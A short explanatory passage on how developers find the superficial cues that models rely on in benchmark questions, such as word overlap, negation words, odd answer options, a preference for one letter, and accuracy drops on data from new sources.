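Researchers can run these tests only on cues they have already thought of. Song and colleagues' survey lists useful candidates, including words shared between a question and a passage, negation words, writing style, and options that stand out from the rest, such as the only odd number among even ones. An order-invariant model could still use all of them.

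Developers may find other cues indirectly. They can train a simple model on superficial features alone, as Blevins and Quigley did with guesses about a molecule's author, and see how well it predicts the label. They can also count a model's outputs, which is enough to reveal a preference for the letter D. Testing on data from a source not used in training can reveal that a model relies on a cue nobody has named, provided the cue misleads there. A drop in accuracy on such data does not identify the cue, and may come from unfamiliar material, but it gives developers a place to start looking.
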